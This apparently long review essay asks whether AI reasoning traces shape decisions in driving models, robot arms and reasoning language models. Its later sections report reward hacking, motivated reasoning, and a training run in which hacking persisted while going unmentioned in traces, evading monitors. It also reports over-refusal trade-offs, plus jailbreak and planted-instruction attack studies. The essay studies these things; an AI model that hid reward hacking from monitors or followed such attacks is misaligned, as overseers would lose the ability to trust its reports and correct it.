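In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of these tests at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Their models learned two tasks. In one, a car in an underground car park has to find the exit, a lift, or a particular floor or zone, and the model outputs a command such as "turn right". In the other, the model plans a path of five points towards a target on the road, such as a parked car.

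The researchers first replaced the model's trace with a fixed one, regardless of the camera image. For the car park, the fixed trace contained a description of a right-turn exit sign and the conclusion that the car should turn right. In a second test, they kept the model's own trace but reversed its directions, so that "turn left" became "turn right". They scored commands by F1, which is high only if a model gives the right commands and few wrong ones, and paths by their average distance from the correct path.

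| Trace given to the model | Command F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Fixed trace, usually wrong | 11.84% | 2.00 m |
| Its own, with directions reversed | 16.80% | 1.88 m |

The command clearly depended on the trace. The second test seems to be evidence of simple copying from the trace, although Lin and colleagues say it rules that out. In their example, the edited trace still cites a left-turn sign but concludes that the car should turn right. If the model had used the reasons, it could have detected the contradiction. Its low score suggests that it mostly copied the conclusion. The test therefore shows that the trace's conclusion affects the command but provides no evidence that its causal content does.

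The path barely depended on the trace. Blanking out the trace reduced the probability of the correct command by a factor of about six, but reduced the probability of the correct path by only about 9%.

### When reasoning helps and when it harms

Whether the model benefits from its reasoning trace is a separate question. Lin and colleagues trained models with and without reasoning, starting from three models that shared a design, including a 7-billion-parameter language model, but differed in how much training they had already received.

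| Earlier training | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning | Path error without | Path error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking images to text only | 63.73% | 68.89% | 2.23 m | 1.95 m |
| Plus general driving | 70.40% | 69.13% | 1.75 m | 1.87 m |
| Plus signs and objects | 73.49% | 72.14% | 1.82 m | 1.83 m |

Reasoning helped the weakest model considerably and made the other two slightly worse at commands. A weak model may need the text to work out what a sign implies, while a stronger one may be able to go straight from the sign to the command, so reasoning only adds a chance of error. If so, reasoning might also help a strong model in conditions where its training is of little use. The study can't test this because its test data came from the same kinds of scenes as its training data.

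The researchers then trained models to decide first and explain afterwards. They also repeated the comparison with OpenVLA, the open robot model, on 90 simulated tasks such as putting a book on a shelf.

| Training and order of output | Command F1 | Path error | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.49% | 1.82 m | 62.0% |
| Reason, then act | 72.14% | 1.83 m | 67.1% |
| Reason, then act, with improved traces | 73.85% | 1.74 m | not tested |
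| Decide, then explain | 74.50% | 1.80 m | 69.2% |
| Trained on both orders, reasons first | 71.71% | 1.87 m | not tested |
| Trained on both orders, decides first | 74.04% | 1.83 m | not tested |

Deciding first gave the best results for commands and for the robot, though the last gap for the robot is modest, about 19 of 900 trials. In driving, the model that decided first also did slightly better than the one without reasoning, even though its explanation came too late to affect the decision. This is probably because learning to write explanations made the model better at interpreting the scene, as Chen and colleagues found with their robots.

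Lin and colleagues caution that the two orders differ in training as well as in use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning before acting. The model trained on both orders is a better test because its weights are the same whichever order it uses. It scored 2.3 percentage points higher on commands when it decided first than when it reasoned first. In their abstract, Lin and colleagues also describe a test in which a model trained only to reason first has to decide first, but they report no result for it.

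With the improved traces, the model that reasoned first planned the most accurate paths, so deciding first may not always be better. These traces were about 40% shorter than the originals, mentioned 0.3 irrelevant features on average instead of 4.2, and left out the generic safety advice that appeared in 85% of the originals. The result supports NVIDIA's complaint about vague traces, but the new traces differ in length and relevance as well as causal structure, so we can't attribute the gain to causal structure alone. The paper also doesn't report results for a model that decides first and trains on the improved traces.

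Deciding first is faster because, when a car needs only the command, its model can stop generating text after about 3 words or word fragments instead of 133. But the reasons then cannot prevent a bad decision, and a program that monitors them can detect the decision only after the model has made it.

### Depending on a trace without gaining from it

The drop from 72% to 12% seems to contradict DriveMind, where planning hardly depended on reasoning. Song and colleagues also ran a replacement test, inserting a driving decision from a different, incompatible scene into the trace. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. A harmless change of path might not affect the score, but the score would surely have fallen further if the car had followed contradictory decisions.

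Much of the conflict disappears when we compare the same type of output. DriveMind measures paths, and at Li Auto a wrong trace hardly changed the path either. The collapse was in the command, a short phrase that the trace already contains. The model can copy "turn right" from its own text, but it can't copy the coordinates of five points, so it has to get those from elsewhere. In DriveMind it could get them from the car's speed and recent positions. Li Auto's models had only the camera image and an instruction, which suggests that a model can produce a path without relying on the trace even when it lacks speed and position data.

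Agents that choose between distinct actions in text behave more like Li Auto's command model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gave an agent the prompt from one decision and most of the reasoning from another. When the two called for different actions, the agent preferred the action that matched the reasoning in 68.9% of cases.

A model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it. Similarly, a driver who always follows a passenger's directions will get lost if they are wrong, but can do just as well alone if he knows the town equally well. Li Auto's strongest model scored 60 points lower when given a wrong trace, yet a model trained without traces outscored it by 1.35 points. Replacing a trace shows whether this model uses it, and retraining without traces shows whether another model could do as well without them, but neither result implies the other.

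This would also explain NVIDIA's results. Its reasoning model planned better paths than the path-only version, yet Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo's paths respond only weakly to the meaning of its traces. These findings can both be true if much of the gain comes from what the model learns during training. The traces still have some influence on the path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) introduces a way to weaken or amplify this influence in a trained driving model. Adjusting its strength to the situation gave better driving in simulation than any fixed setting tested.

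The wording of a trace may affect how much a model uses it. *ARC* (2026) reports that a robot's action module attended little to ordinary descriptions of its task, and considerably more to traces that linked the current state, the intended effect and the movement. This hints that causal content matters, though attention is a poor measure of how much a trace influences the action.

Answering causal questions well doesn't guarantee good path planning either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Across the ten driving models, accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with accuracy in planning paths, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate link.

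### Pinocchio, a critic for consistency

If a model's actions tend not to depend on its reasoning, developers could try to train it so that they do. Foutter and colleagues first checked whether better driving already brings better reasoning. For 200 clips, an annotator compared the reasoning traces that an Alpamayo model wrote before and after reinforcement learning, and the researchers recorded which version planned the more accurate path. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, but sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reasoning improved too. The sample is too small to establish how strong this link is, especially once divided into six groups.

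They then defined five checks for an output:

1. The description of the scene matches the camera image.
2. The justification fits the scene.
3. The named decision follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the named decision.
5. The path carries out the justification.

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro applied the checks to 40,000 examples, some with deliberate contradictions. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority label from four human annotators 87 to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers used Gemini's labels to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, which estimates the probability that an output passes each check. On new examples, Pinocchio was 87% accurate overall, but only 78% accurate on whether the justification fits the scene.

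Pinocchio then served as a critic during reinforcement learning. The reward for each output was

reward = −(path error) + log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄ + log p₅ + (format reward),

where p₁ to p₅ are Pinocchio's estimates. The logarithms make one glaring contradiction expensive. If every estimate is 0.9, the five terms add up to −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.01, they add up to −5.0, so a model can't compensate for a contradiction by doing well on the other checks.

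The researchers trained several models on American data, from the same starting point but with different rewards, and tested them on German roads.

| Reward | Path error | Passes all five checks | Path carries out decision | Path carries out justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Path fits own trace better than others | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
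| Agreement with a reference answer | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training for path accuracy. A simpler method raised it by 14 points by having an off-the-shelf model grade each output against a reference answer, much as NVIDIA had done. Another method rewarded a model when its path was more probable given its own trace than given traces for other manoeuvres. This comes closest to rewarding dependence on the trace, but it left consistency almost unchanged.

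Gemini also graded the final results. Since Pinocchio learned from Gemini's labels, some of its advantage may reflect Gemini's particular judgments, including its mistakes.

The German results don't show that consistency makes driving more robust. Path error was 12% higher on German roads than on American roads for the model trained with Pinocchio, and 11% higher for the one trained on path accuracy alone. Consistency was 3 to 4 percentage points lower on German roads for both models.

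### Sixty-six painted-in hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected the benefit to appear in rare emergencies, so they used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 German scenes. They then used Gemini to judge whether the driving model's reasoning identified the hazard, whether its path changed sensibly, and whether the reasoning and path together suited the hazard. The paper gives the results as percentages. Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes rather than 66, so one of its results is probably missing.

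| Model | Reasoning fits hazard | Path fits hazard | Both fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 (18.2%) | 21 of 66 (31.8%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Trained on path accuracy | 11 of 66 (16.7%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trained on reference answers | 6 of 66 (9.1%) | 14 of 66 (21.2%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 (16.9%) | 10 of 65 (15.4%) | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

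The paper's claim of a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo is therefore based on five scenes against three. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 70% of the time. The difference in paths, 21 scenes against 10, is harder to attribute to chance. But Alpamayo differs from the Pinocchio model in size, inputs and training, so this doesn't show that consistency caused the difference. The model trained on path accuracy from the same starting point is a fairer comparison. The difference there, 21 scenes against 16, could easily be due to chance.

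The counts also show that, even after training for consistency, the path does not always depend on the trace. The Pinocchio model's path fitted the hazard in 21 scenes, but its reasoning fitted in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted sensibly to something its reasoning had missed or described badly. The sensible reaction protects the cyclist, but the mismatch makes the trace less useful for predicting what the car will do.

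All the edited scenes contained a hazard, so the test can't show whether a model is responding to danger or to any unusual patch in the image. Oh and Lee found that driving models often do the latter. Painting harmless objects into the same scenes would have provided a control. The low scores are less ambiguous, since every model failed to respond coherently in more than 90% of scenes. However, none had been trained on AI-generated images.

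### Checking the action before the robot moves

Developers can also leave the model as it is and block actions that don't match its stated plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, did this with a robot arm in simulation. The robot's model breaks an instruction into steps and writes, for example, that it now needs to pick up the soup. Their method, SEAL, then works as follows:

1. The model proposes ten different sequences of movements for that step.
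2. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
3. GPT-4o compares images of the predicted result with the written step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

If the model writes "soup" but one of its proposed sequences picks up the cream cheese, the check should reject that sequence. The trace therefore affects the action by design, because changing the written step changes which movements can pass.

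The researchers compared SEAL with the same reasoning model without the check and with a model that does not reason. They tested each on ten familiar tasks, four altered versions of those tasks, and thirteen new combinations of familiar skills, with 50 trials per task.

| Conditions | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Instructions reworded | 73% | 86% | 95% |
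| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New camera angle and background | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

Reasoning alone helped most when the instruction was new. Breaking an unfamiliar combination into familiar steps more than doubled the success rate, much as in the Greek-letter puzzles. Reasoning didn't help when the camera angle was new, because the robot couldn't place its gripper accurately even with a correct plan. The check raised the success rate by 20 percentage points with the new camera angle and by 15 on new combinations.

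Choosing among ten attempts could improve results regardless of the plan, so Wu and colleagues also tested a method that uses a learned estimate of success to pick among ten samples from the non-reasoning model. It reached only 23% with the new camera angle and 16% on new combinations. Sampling alone is not enough, but this control lacks both the written plan and GPT-4o's knowledge. Having GPT-4o check each outcome against the original instruction would have shown how much the plan contributes.

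The results also depend on unusually accurate predictions, because the simulator that predicts each outcome is the same one in which the robot acts. The robot can effectively try ten sequences and keep one that worked. A real robot would need a learned world model, which may be least accurate in unfamiliar conditions. The check also can't help when all of a model's proposals are bad. Models trained on only ten tasks succeeded 18% of the time on new combinations without the check and 16% with it.

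The larger limitation for safety is that SEAL checks whether the action matches the plan but doesn't judge the plan itself. If the model plans to put a metal can in the microwave, SEAL helps it do so. SEAL protects against a robot departing from a sound plan, and Wu and colleagues found that most failures on familiar tasks were of this kind.

The check has to work differently for cars because their traces refer to things in the scene, while their paths are lists of coordinates. To check whether a car "yields to the cyclist", a program has to work out where the cyclist is and what yielding would look like on that road. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that translates between the trace and the path while the car is driving.

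## Whether thinking changes a language model's safety decisions

Reasoning models are language models that write a long trace, called their thinking, before answering. When such a model receives a questionable request, it must decide whether to help or refuse. It can write its decision in the trace and then act on it, much as Li Auto's model copied "turn right" from its own text. One might therefore expect reasoning to affect refusals more than it affects a car's path.

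### The case for more thinking

Models learn to refuse from examples of harmful requests. Someone who wants harmful help can deliberately create a distribution shift by wording a request so that it resembles none of those examples. A model that answers immediately may fail to recognize the harm, but one that thinks first could work out what its answer would be used for, compare that with its rules and refuse. The same steps should prevent over-refusal, because a model that considers what a question means can recognize that asking how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless, even if it sounds alarming. If this argument is right, thinking should reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal, whereas a model that only becomes more cautious will comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones.

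Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested part of this argument in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini think for different lengths of time while people and programs tried to make them break rules. They gave the models no training against these attacks. Because only each model's thinking time changed, the comparison is good evidence about the effect of thinking.

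More thinking helped a lot when the rule was clear. In one task, the model had to answer a question using a web page where researchers had planted instructions to output a certain word. With enough thinking, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. Results were similar for attacks that tried to make the model give a specific wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to violate OpenAI's policies on subjects such as self-harm and extremism, without knowing how long it was thinking. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of thinking, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

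| | Least thinking | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Most thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per violation | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, though the middle three levels hardly differed. The table counts only violations, so a model that simply refused more requests of every kind would also have scored better.

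More thinking made the models substantially safer against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, which are wordings of harmful requests designed to get past a model's safety training. But when a program could keep rewording a harmful request in response to the model's answers, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the reworded requests, which often asked for information with legitimate uses. Even human judges disagreed about whether answering them broke the policy.

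Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix a vague one. A model can behave safely only if it can separate instructions from other text, suitable rules exist, it knows those rules, and it can apply them to cases unlike its training data. They claim evidence only for the last condition, the one that concerns distribution shift.

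### Where extra thinking stops helping

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning trace, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by making the model answer as soon as it reached the chosen length and continue thinking if it finished early.

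When the researchers told the models to ignore any instructions inside a document, longer thinking helped them do so. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest thinking limit and 75% at the highest. It also got better at keeping a secret that its instructions told it to protect. Longer thinking made little difference on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit. In the tasks where thinking helped, the prompt contained the rule, so the model could refer to it while thinking. For harmful requests, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training about which requests to refuse.

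These results concern the final answer. If an outsider can read the trace, longer thinking can be a disadvantage, because the trace may contain the very information that the answer withholds. Suppose each token has at least a probability p of revealing something unsafe, given everything before it. Then

probability that a trace of L tokens reveals something ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in ten thousand, this probability is 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000. When the researchers judged the traces instead of the answers, refusals of harmful requests were 20 to 40 percentage points less reliable at the highest limit than at the lowest. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can see or act on the trace.

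Thinking longer also has limited benefit when an attacker slightly alters an image to make a model misidentify what it shows. OpenAI's image-reading version of o1 misclassified 46% of such images with little thinking and 39% with the most. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) explains this by proposing that thinking adds robustness only to the extent that the components of an unfamiliar input resemble the training data.

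The researchers tested this on models with different amounts of training on altered images. Each model had to describe a photograph and ignore some text inside it, while an attacker altered the image to make the model repeat that text. The instruction to ignore the text gave no protection to the model with no such training, but it made the attacker's text much less probable for the model with the most training. The researchers also retrained only the image-processing part of a reasoning model that had gained little from longer thinking. Longer thinking then considerably improved its accuracy on altered images.

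One of the images showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model's trace contained 28 mentions of the snout, and the model identified the insect correctly. The original model's trace contained four mentions, described the snout as absent and ended in the wrong answer. More thinking can't recover a feature that the model has failed to detect, just as a correct plan didn't help a robot arm that couldn't place its gripper from a new camera angle. Images that an attacker has optimised are an extreme case, and a model may perform better under ordinary changes such as fog.

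McDonald and colleagues also found that repeating a correct description of the picture several times in the prompt, with no reasoning involved, made models with enough earlier training harder to mislead. Some of the gain from longer reasoning traces could likewise come from repeating relevant facts, and none of these studies separates that effect from the effect of causal reasoning.

### A decision visible in the first token

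*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) is the most direct published test of whether models use their thinking to decide what to refuse. The Princeton researchers studied four open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download and examine) with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers deliberately used difficult prompts: 2,500 harmful ones, most of them disguised to get past safety training, and 2,885 benign ones, most of which looked harmful. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of these harmful prompts but only 12% of those in an older, plainer collection. Four other models classified each final answer as a refusal or not. The researchers reported harmful compliance as a share of the harmful prompts and over-refusal as a share of the benign ones.

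Ri and colleagues first tested whether they could predict the outcome before the model had done any visible thinking. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, for each token it processes. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from the hidden representation of the trace's first token whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested the probe on prompts it had not trained on.

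The researchers report the probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a random prompt the model went on to refuse a higher score than a random prompt it went on to answer. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76 to 88% of the time, giving refused and answered prompts equal weight. The first word of the trace was almost useless for prediction, so the information lay in the hidden representation and not in the text. The researchers also found the signal while the model was reading the prompt. It was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

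The probe may be able to predict the outcome before the model has decided it. A lawyer who reads a case file may predict the verdict correctly before the judge has considered the case, because the file contains the facts on which the judge will rely. Similarly, the probe could be detecting features of the request that the model will later use in its thinking. A useful control would be a probe given only another model's representation of the same prompts. If it predicted the first model's refusals equally well, the early signal would be mostly information about the request. Researchers have to change the thinking to find out whether it contributes to the decision.

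### Thinking switched off, cut short and prolonged

Ri and colleagues did this in several ways. They sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length. They then sampled eight answers from each shortened trace and calculated

4q(1 − q),

where q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Even after only 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model. If 95% of the answers agreed, the value would be 0.19, so the first fifth of the trace usually settled how the model would answer from that point.

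This measure compares answers drawn from the same shortened trace with one another, so it would also be low if a model consistently refused after a fifth of its thinking and consistently complied after all of it. Switching thinking off gives a better idea of its total effect. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority decisions. The decision stayed the same for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

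Thinking changed some decisions, up to 30% in one case. But no model became better at handling both harmful and benign prompts, though Phi was a mild exception under a more lenient count that included small shifts in the probability of refusal. With thinking, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds of prompt, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both.

Like switching thinking on, longer thinking made three of the models more compliant and GPT-OSS more cautious. Forcing any of the models to think past the point where they would have stopped changed little, which agrees with Wu, Xiang and colleagues' experiment, where the results for harmful requests also barely changed. As with the robots, some of the difference between thinking on and off may only reflect how oddly a model behaves without the reasoning trace it was trained with.

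### Changes of mind that change nothing

Reasoning traces often seem to swing between refusing a request and complying with it. A model might write that a request seems dangerous, then that the user is probably a student, then that it should be careful after all. Ri and colleagues tested whether such swings affect the answer. They had three leading commercial models label every sentence in the traces for 500 prompts as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing.

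They cut the trace just before each swing and sampled 100 answers, then did the same just after it. If the trace influences the decision, a swing towards refusal should be followed by more refusals. Depending on the model, 71 to 92% of swings produced no statistically significant change in the answers. About three quarters of the swings occurred when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed, so the earlier text had already largely determined the answer. Swings that had a significant effect nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the text.

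This is stronger evidence than the probe because it compares what the model does with and without a particular passage, but it can miss small effects. If a swing raised the refusal rate from 50% to 60%, 100 answers on each side would usually be too few to detect it. Some of the ineffective swings may also be labelling errors, because the three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences and the researchers generally used the majority label. Neither problem is likely to account for a majority as large as 92%, but the true share of swings that matter could be higher than the study suggests.

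### Better judgment or more caution

Many developers have tried to make reasoning models safer by changing how the models think. Ri and colleagues tested nine such methods on four models. Three of the methods insert text into the reasoning trace, and six retrain the model. No method reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any of the four models.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkSafe, one of the retraining methods. The paper explains that a model may know a request is harmful but help anyway because its training has made it strongly inclined to follow instructions. The researchers tell the model that certain prompts are harmful and that it should refuse, then record its thinking and refusals. They add the model's ordinary answers to benign prompts, remove anything that a safety classifier rejects, and train the model on the rest without the extra instruction.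 The model therefore learns from its own reasoning instead of a larger model's.

The table compares Qwen3-8B after this training with the four original models, as tested by Ri and colleagues.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% |

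ThinkSafe cut harmful compliance by almost two thirds in the least cautious of the four models, but that model then refused nearly half of the benign prompts. After the change, it behaved much like the most cautious of the four.

A rough calculation suggests that ThinkSafe made the model slightly better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, but that most of the change was extra caution. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses if the score is above a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and benign requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold alone until harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 30.9% would have raised over-refusal from 6.0% to about 53%, whereas it actually rose to 44.6%.

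Lee and colleagues report much less over-refusal. After ThinkSafe, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers to 29% of disguised harmful prompts, down from 51%, and its over-refusal rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%. But they trained for three passes through the data instead of one, and they measured over-refusal on XSTest, an easier set of benign prompts. In Ri and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS refused 8% of the prompts in XSTest and 58% of those in a harder set, OR-Bench. ThinkSafe may therefore have little effect on answers to everyday questions but make a model much less useful to, say, a nurse who asks about lethal doses.

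Their comparison with training on bare refusals is more favourable to reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on refusals without reasoning refused 62% of the benign XSTest prompts, compared with 2% for the ThinkSafe version, and complied with more of the disguised harmful prompts. The two methods used different training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. But this is some evidence that reasons in the training data can improve a model's judgment even if the model makes little use of its thinking when it answers, as Chen and colleagues found with robots.

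The simplest inserted text starts the trace with a five-word reminder to think about safety. It reduced Olmo's harmful compliance from 71% to 31% but raised its over-refusal from 21% to 49%. Text at the start of the trace can evidently have a large effect on the decision, which complicates the claim that thinking has little influence. However, the model seems rarely to go on to consider the particular request and revise its first inclination. The reminder made such revisions rarer still, reducing the number of effective swings in Olmo's traces by about 85%.

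### An early decision can be the right one

An early decision can be the right one. Most people would refuse to help with a kidnapping without having to think about it, and an observer could predict their answer from the request. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts are clear enough for a model to decide correctly at once. The probe measures how predictable the model's decision is, so a model that always made the right decision immediately would score as high as one that always made the wrong decision immediately.

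The argument against these models is based on their error rates, since the prompts were difficult enough to leave them many mistakes to correct. Qwen3-8B was initially inclined to help with most of the harmful prompts, and thinking did not correct this. GPT-OSS wrongly refused benign prompts, and thinking tended to make it refuse more of them.

Early signals may also be weaker when a problem requires more work. Ri and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of ordinary reasoning questions, one by Boppana and colleagues and one by Cox and colleagues. The teams could often read the final answer from the first few tokens' representations on easy questions, but much less often on harder ones. A disguised request is hard in that models get it wrong, but the decision may take only one step once the model has recognised the disguise. Thinking could matter much more when a model has to work out the consequences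 of a long plan. For an agent, deciding whether a series of individually harmless commands would delete someone's data is closer to solving the Greek-letter puzzles, in which writing out the steps made a great difference.

The study covers only moderate-sized models and only the choice between refusing and complying. It does not cover deception, privacy or conversations over several turns. In a partial check on size, Ri and colleagues also found the early signal in Qwen3-32B, but they did not test whether changes of decision in that model's reasoning trace affected its answers. The largest commercial models have had far more training in using long traces, and some have learned to reason from written safety rules.

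OpenAI's and Princeton's results are compatible. Thinking helps a model follow a clear rule it has been given, such as an instruction to ignore part of a document. When the hard part is judging whether a request is harmful, the open models that researchers have tested mostly either keep their first inclination or become more cautious or more compliant in general.

### Reasoning towards a conclusion

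If a model's decision comes before its thinking and the thinking rarely changes it, the written reasoning may be a rationalization. Reinforcement learning can encourage this because it rewards the model for its answer, regardless of the reasoning that accompanies it.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, deliberately produced the effect. They trained versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, each to prefer one kind of answer. They rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests. They trained others to recommend a risky option over a safe one, an immediate payment over a larger later one, or the reverse of either preference. They then gave each model written principles that required the opposite of its training and told it to reason through them before answering.

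As training went on, the models followed the principles less and wrote more elaborate justifications for ignoring them. One model argued that it should write a racist essay because the essay would make people angry and lead them to fight racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how far each trace argued towards a conclusion fixed in advance. On a five-point scale, its ratings were within one point of a researcher's in 46 of 50 cases. The ratings rose during training in all five settings, including those unrelated to safety. They rose both for models that learned to prefer risk and for models that learned to avoid it.

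Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means emphasising the reasons for a desired conclusion and playing down the reasons against it. Howe and Carroll distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning. A trace can accurately record how the model reached its answer and still mislead a reader if the process was an attempt to justify that answer. Checking whether the trace matches the action, as SEAL and Pinocchio do, would not reveal motivated reasoning.

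They then tested whether such traces mislead a monitor, a second model that checks the first one's work. With the original Llama 3 8B as the monitor, they counted cases where it correctly recognised a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the trace. Such cases became more common in every setting as training continued. When Gemini was the monitor, the traces misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Developers often use small monitors because they are cheap and fast, so the smaler model's weakness could matter in practice.

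In the main version of the experiment, the prompt made rationalization easy by asking each model for its preferred answer before asking it to go through the principles. Howe and Carroll also ran a version that simply asked the models to follow the principles. Motivated reasoning usually increased in that version too, but less steadily. In both versions, the training completely contradicted the principles, whereas a developer's training and instructions would normally conflict only partly.

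### Google's accidental penalty

In Howe and Carroll's experiments, the model argued openly for the wrong conclusion in its reasoning trace. Training can also remove such evidence from the trace, and a mistake at Google had this effect. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite that mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why the company avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

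The mistake concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Google penalised hacking during training, but in one small run, which was not part of any released model, the penalty also applied to the model's thinking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacking cases in which the model did not mention the hacking rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

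If the signs in the solutions are accurate, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who monitored the run by searching the traces for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the thinking, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing hacking, although it rests on only two runs. The model could also carry out these hacks without writing about them, so the written statement was not a mediator. A penalty on bad reasoning prevents bad behaviour only if the behaviour depends on that reasoning.

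Reasoning traces may also become misleading without a direct penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 study of open models, describes runs with a common training term that penalises a model for drifting too far from its original outputs. The models learned to hack while claiming in their traces that they were really solving the problem. This term discourages unusual text of every kind, so a model may be able to earn the reward with the smallest penalty by changing the few tokens that carry out the hack and leaving its ordinary-sounding explanation alone.

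### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

A model's reasoning trace may look sound but be a rationalization or leave out the real reason for a decision, so researchers need a test that doesn't rely on reading the trace. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a research programme run by Anthropic, judges an explanation by whether it predicts what the model will do when the prompt changes. Suppose a model refuses a chemistry question and explains that the user mentioned a crowded building. If the explanation is right, the model should refuse less often when the same question doesn't mention the building.

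Their method, CHIVE, automates such experiments:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent proposes causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, has the model answer again and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Another model judges how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

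In one case, Google's Gemma model kept making the same error in code that generated random numbers. The investigator attributed this to misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should remove the error. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, not on the explanations, because the investigator may have missed something.

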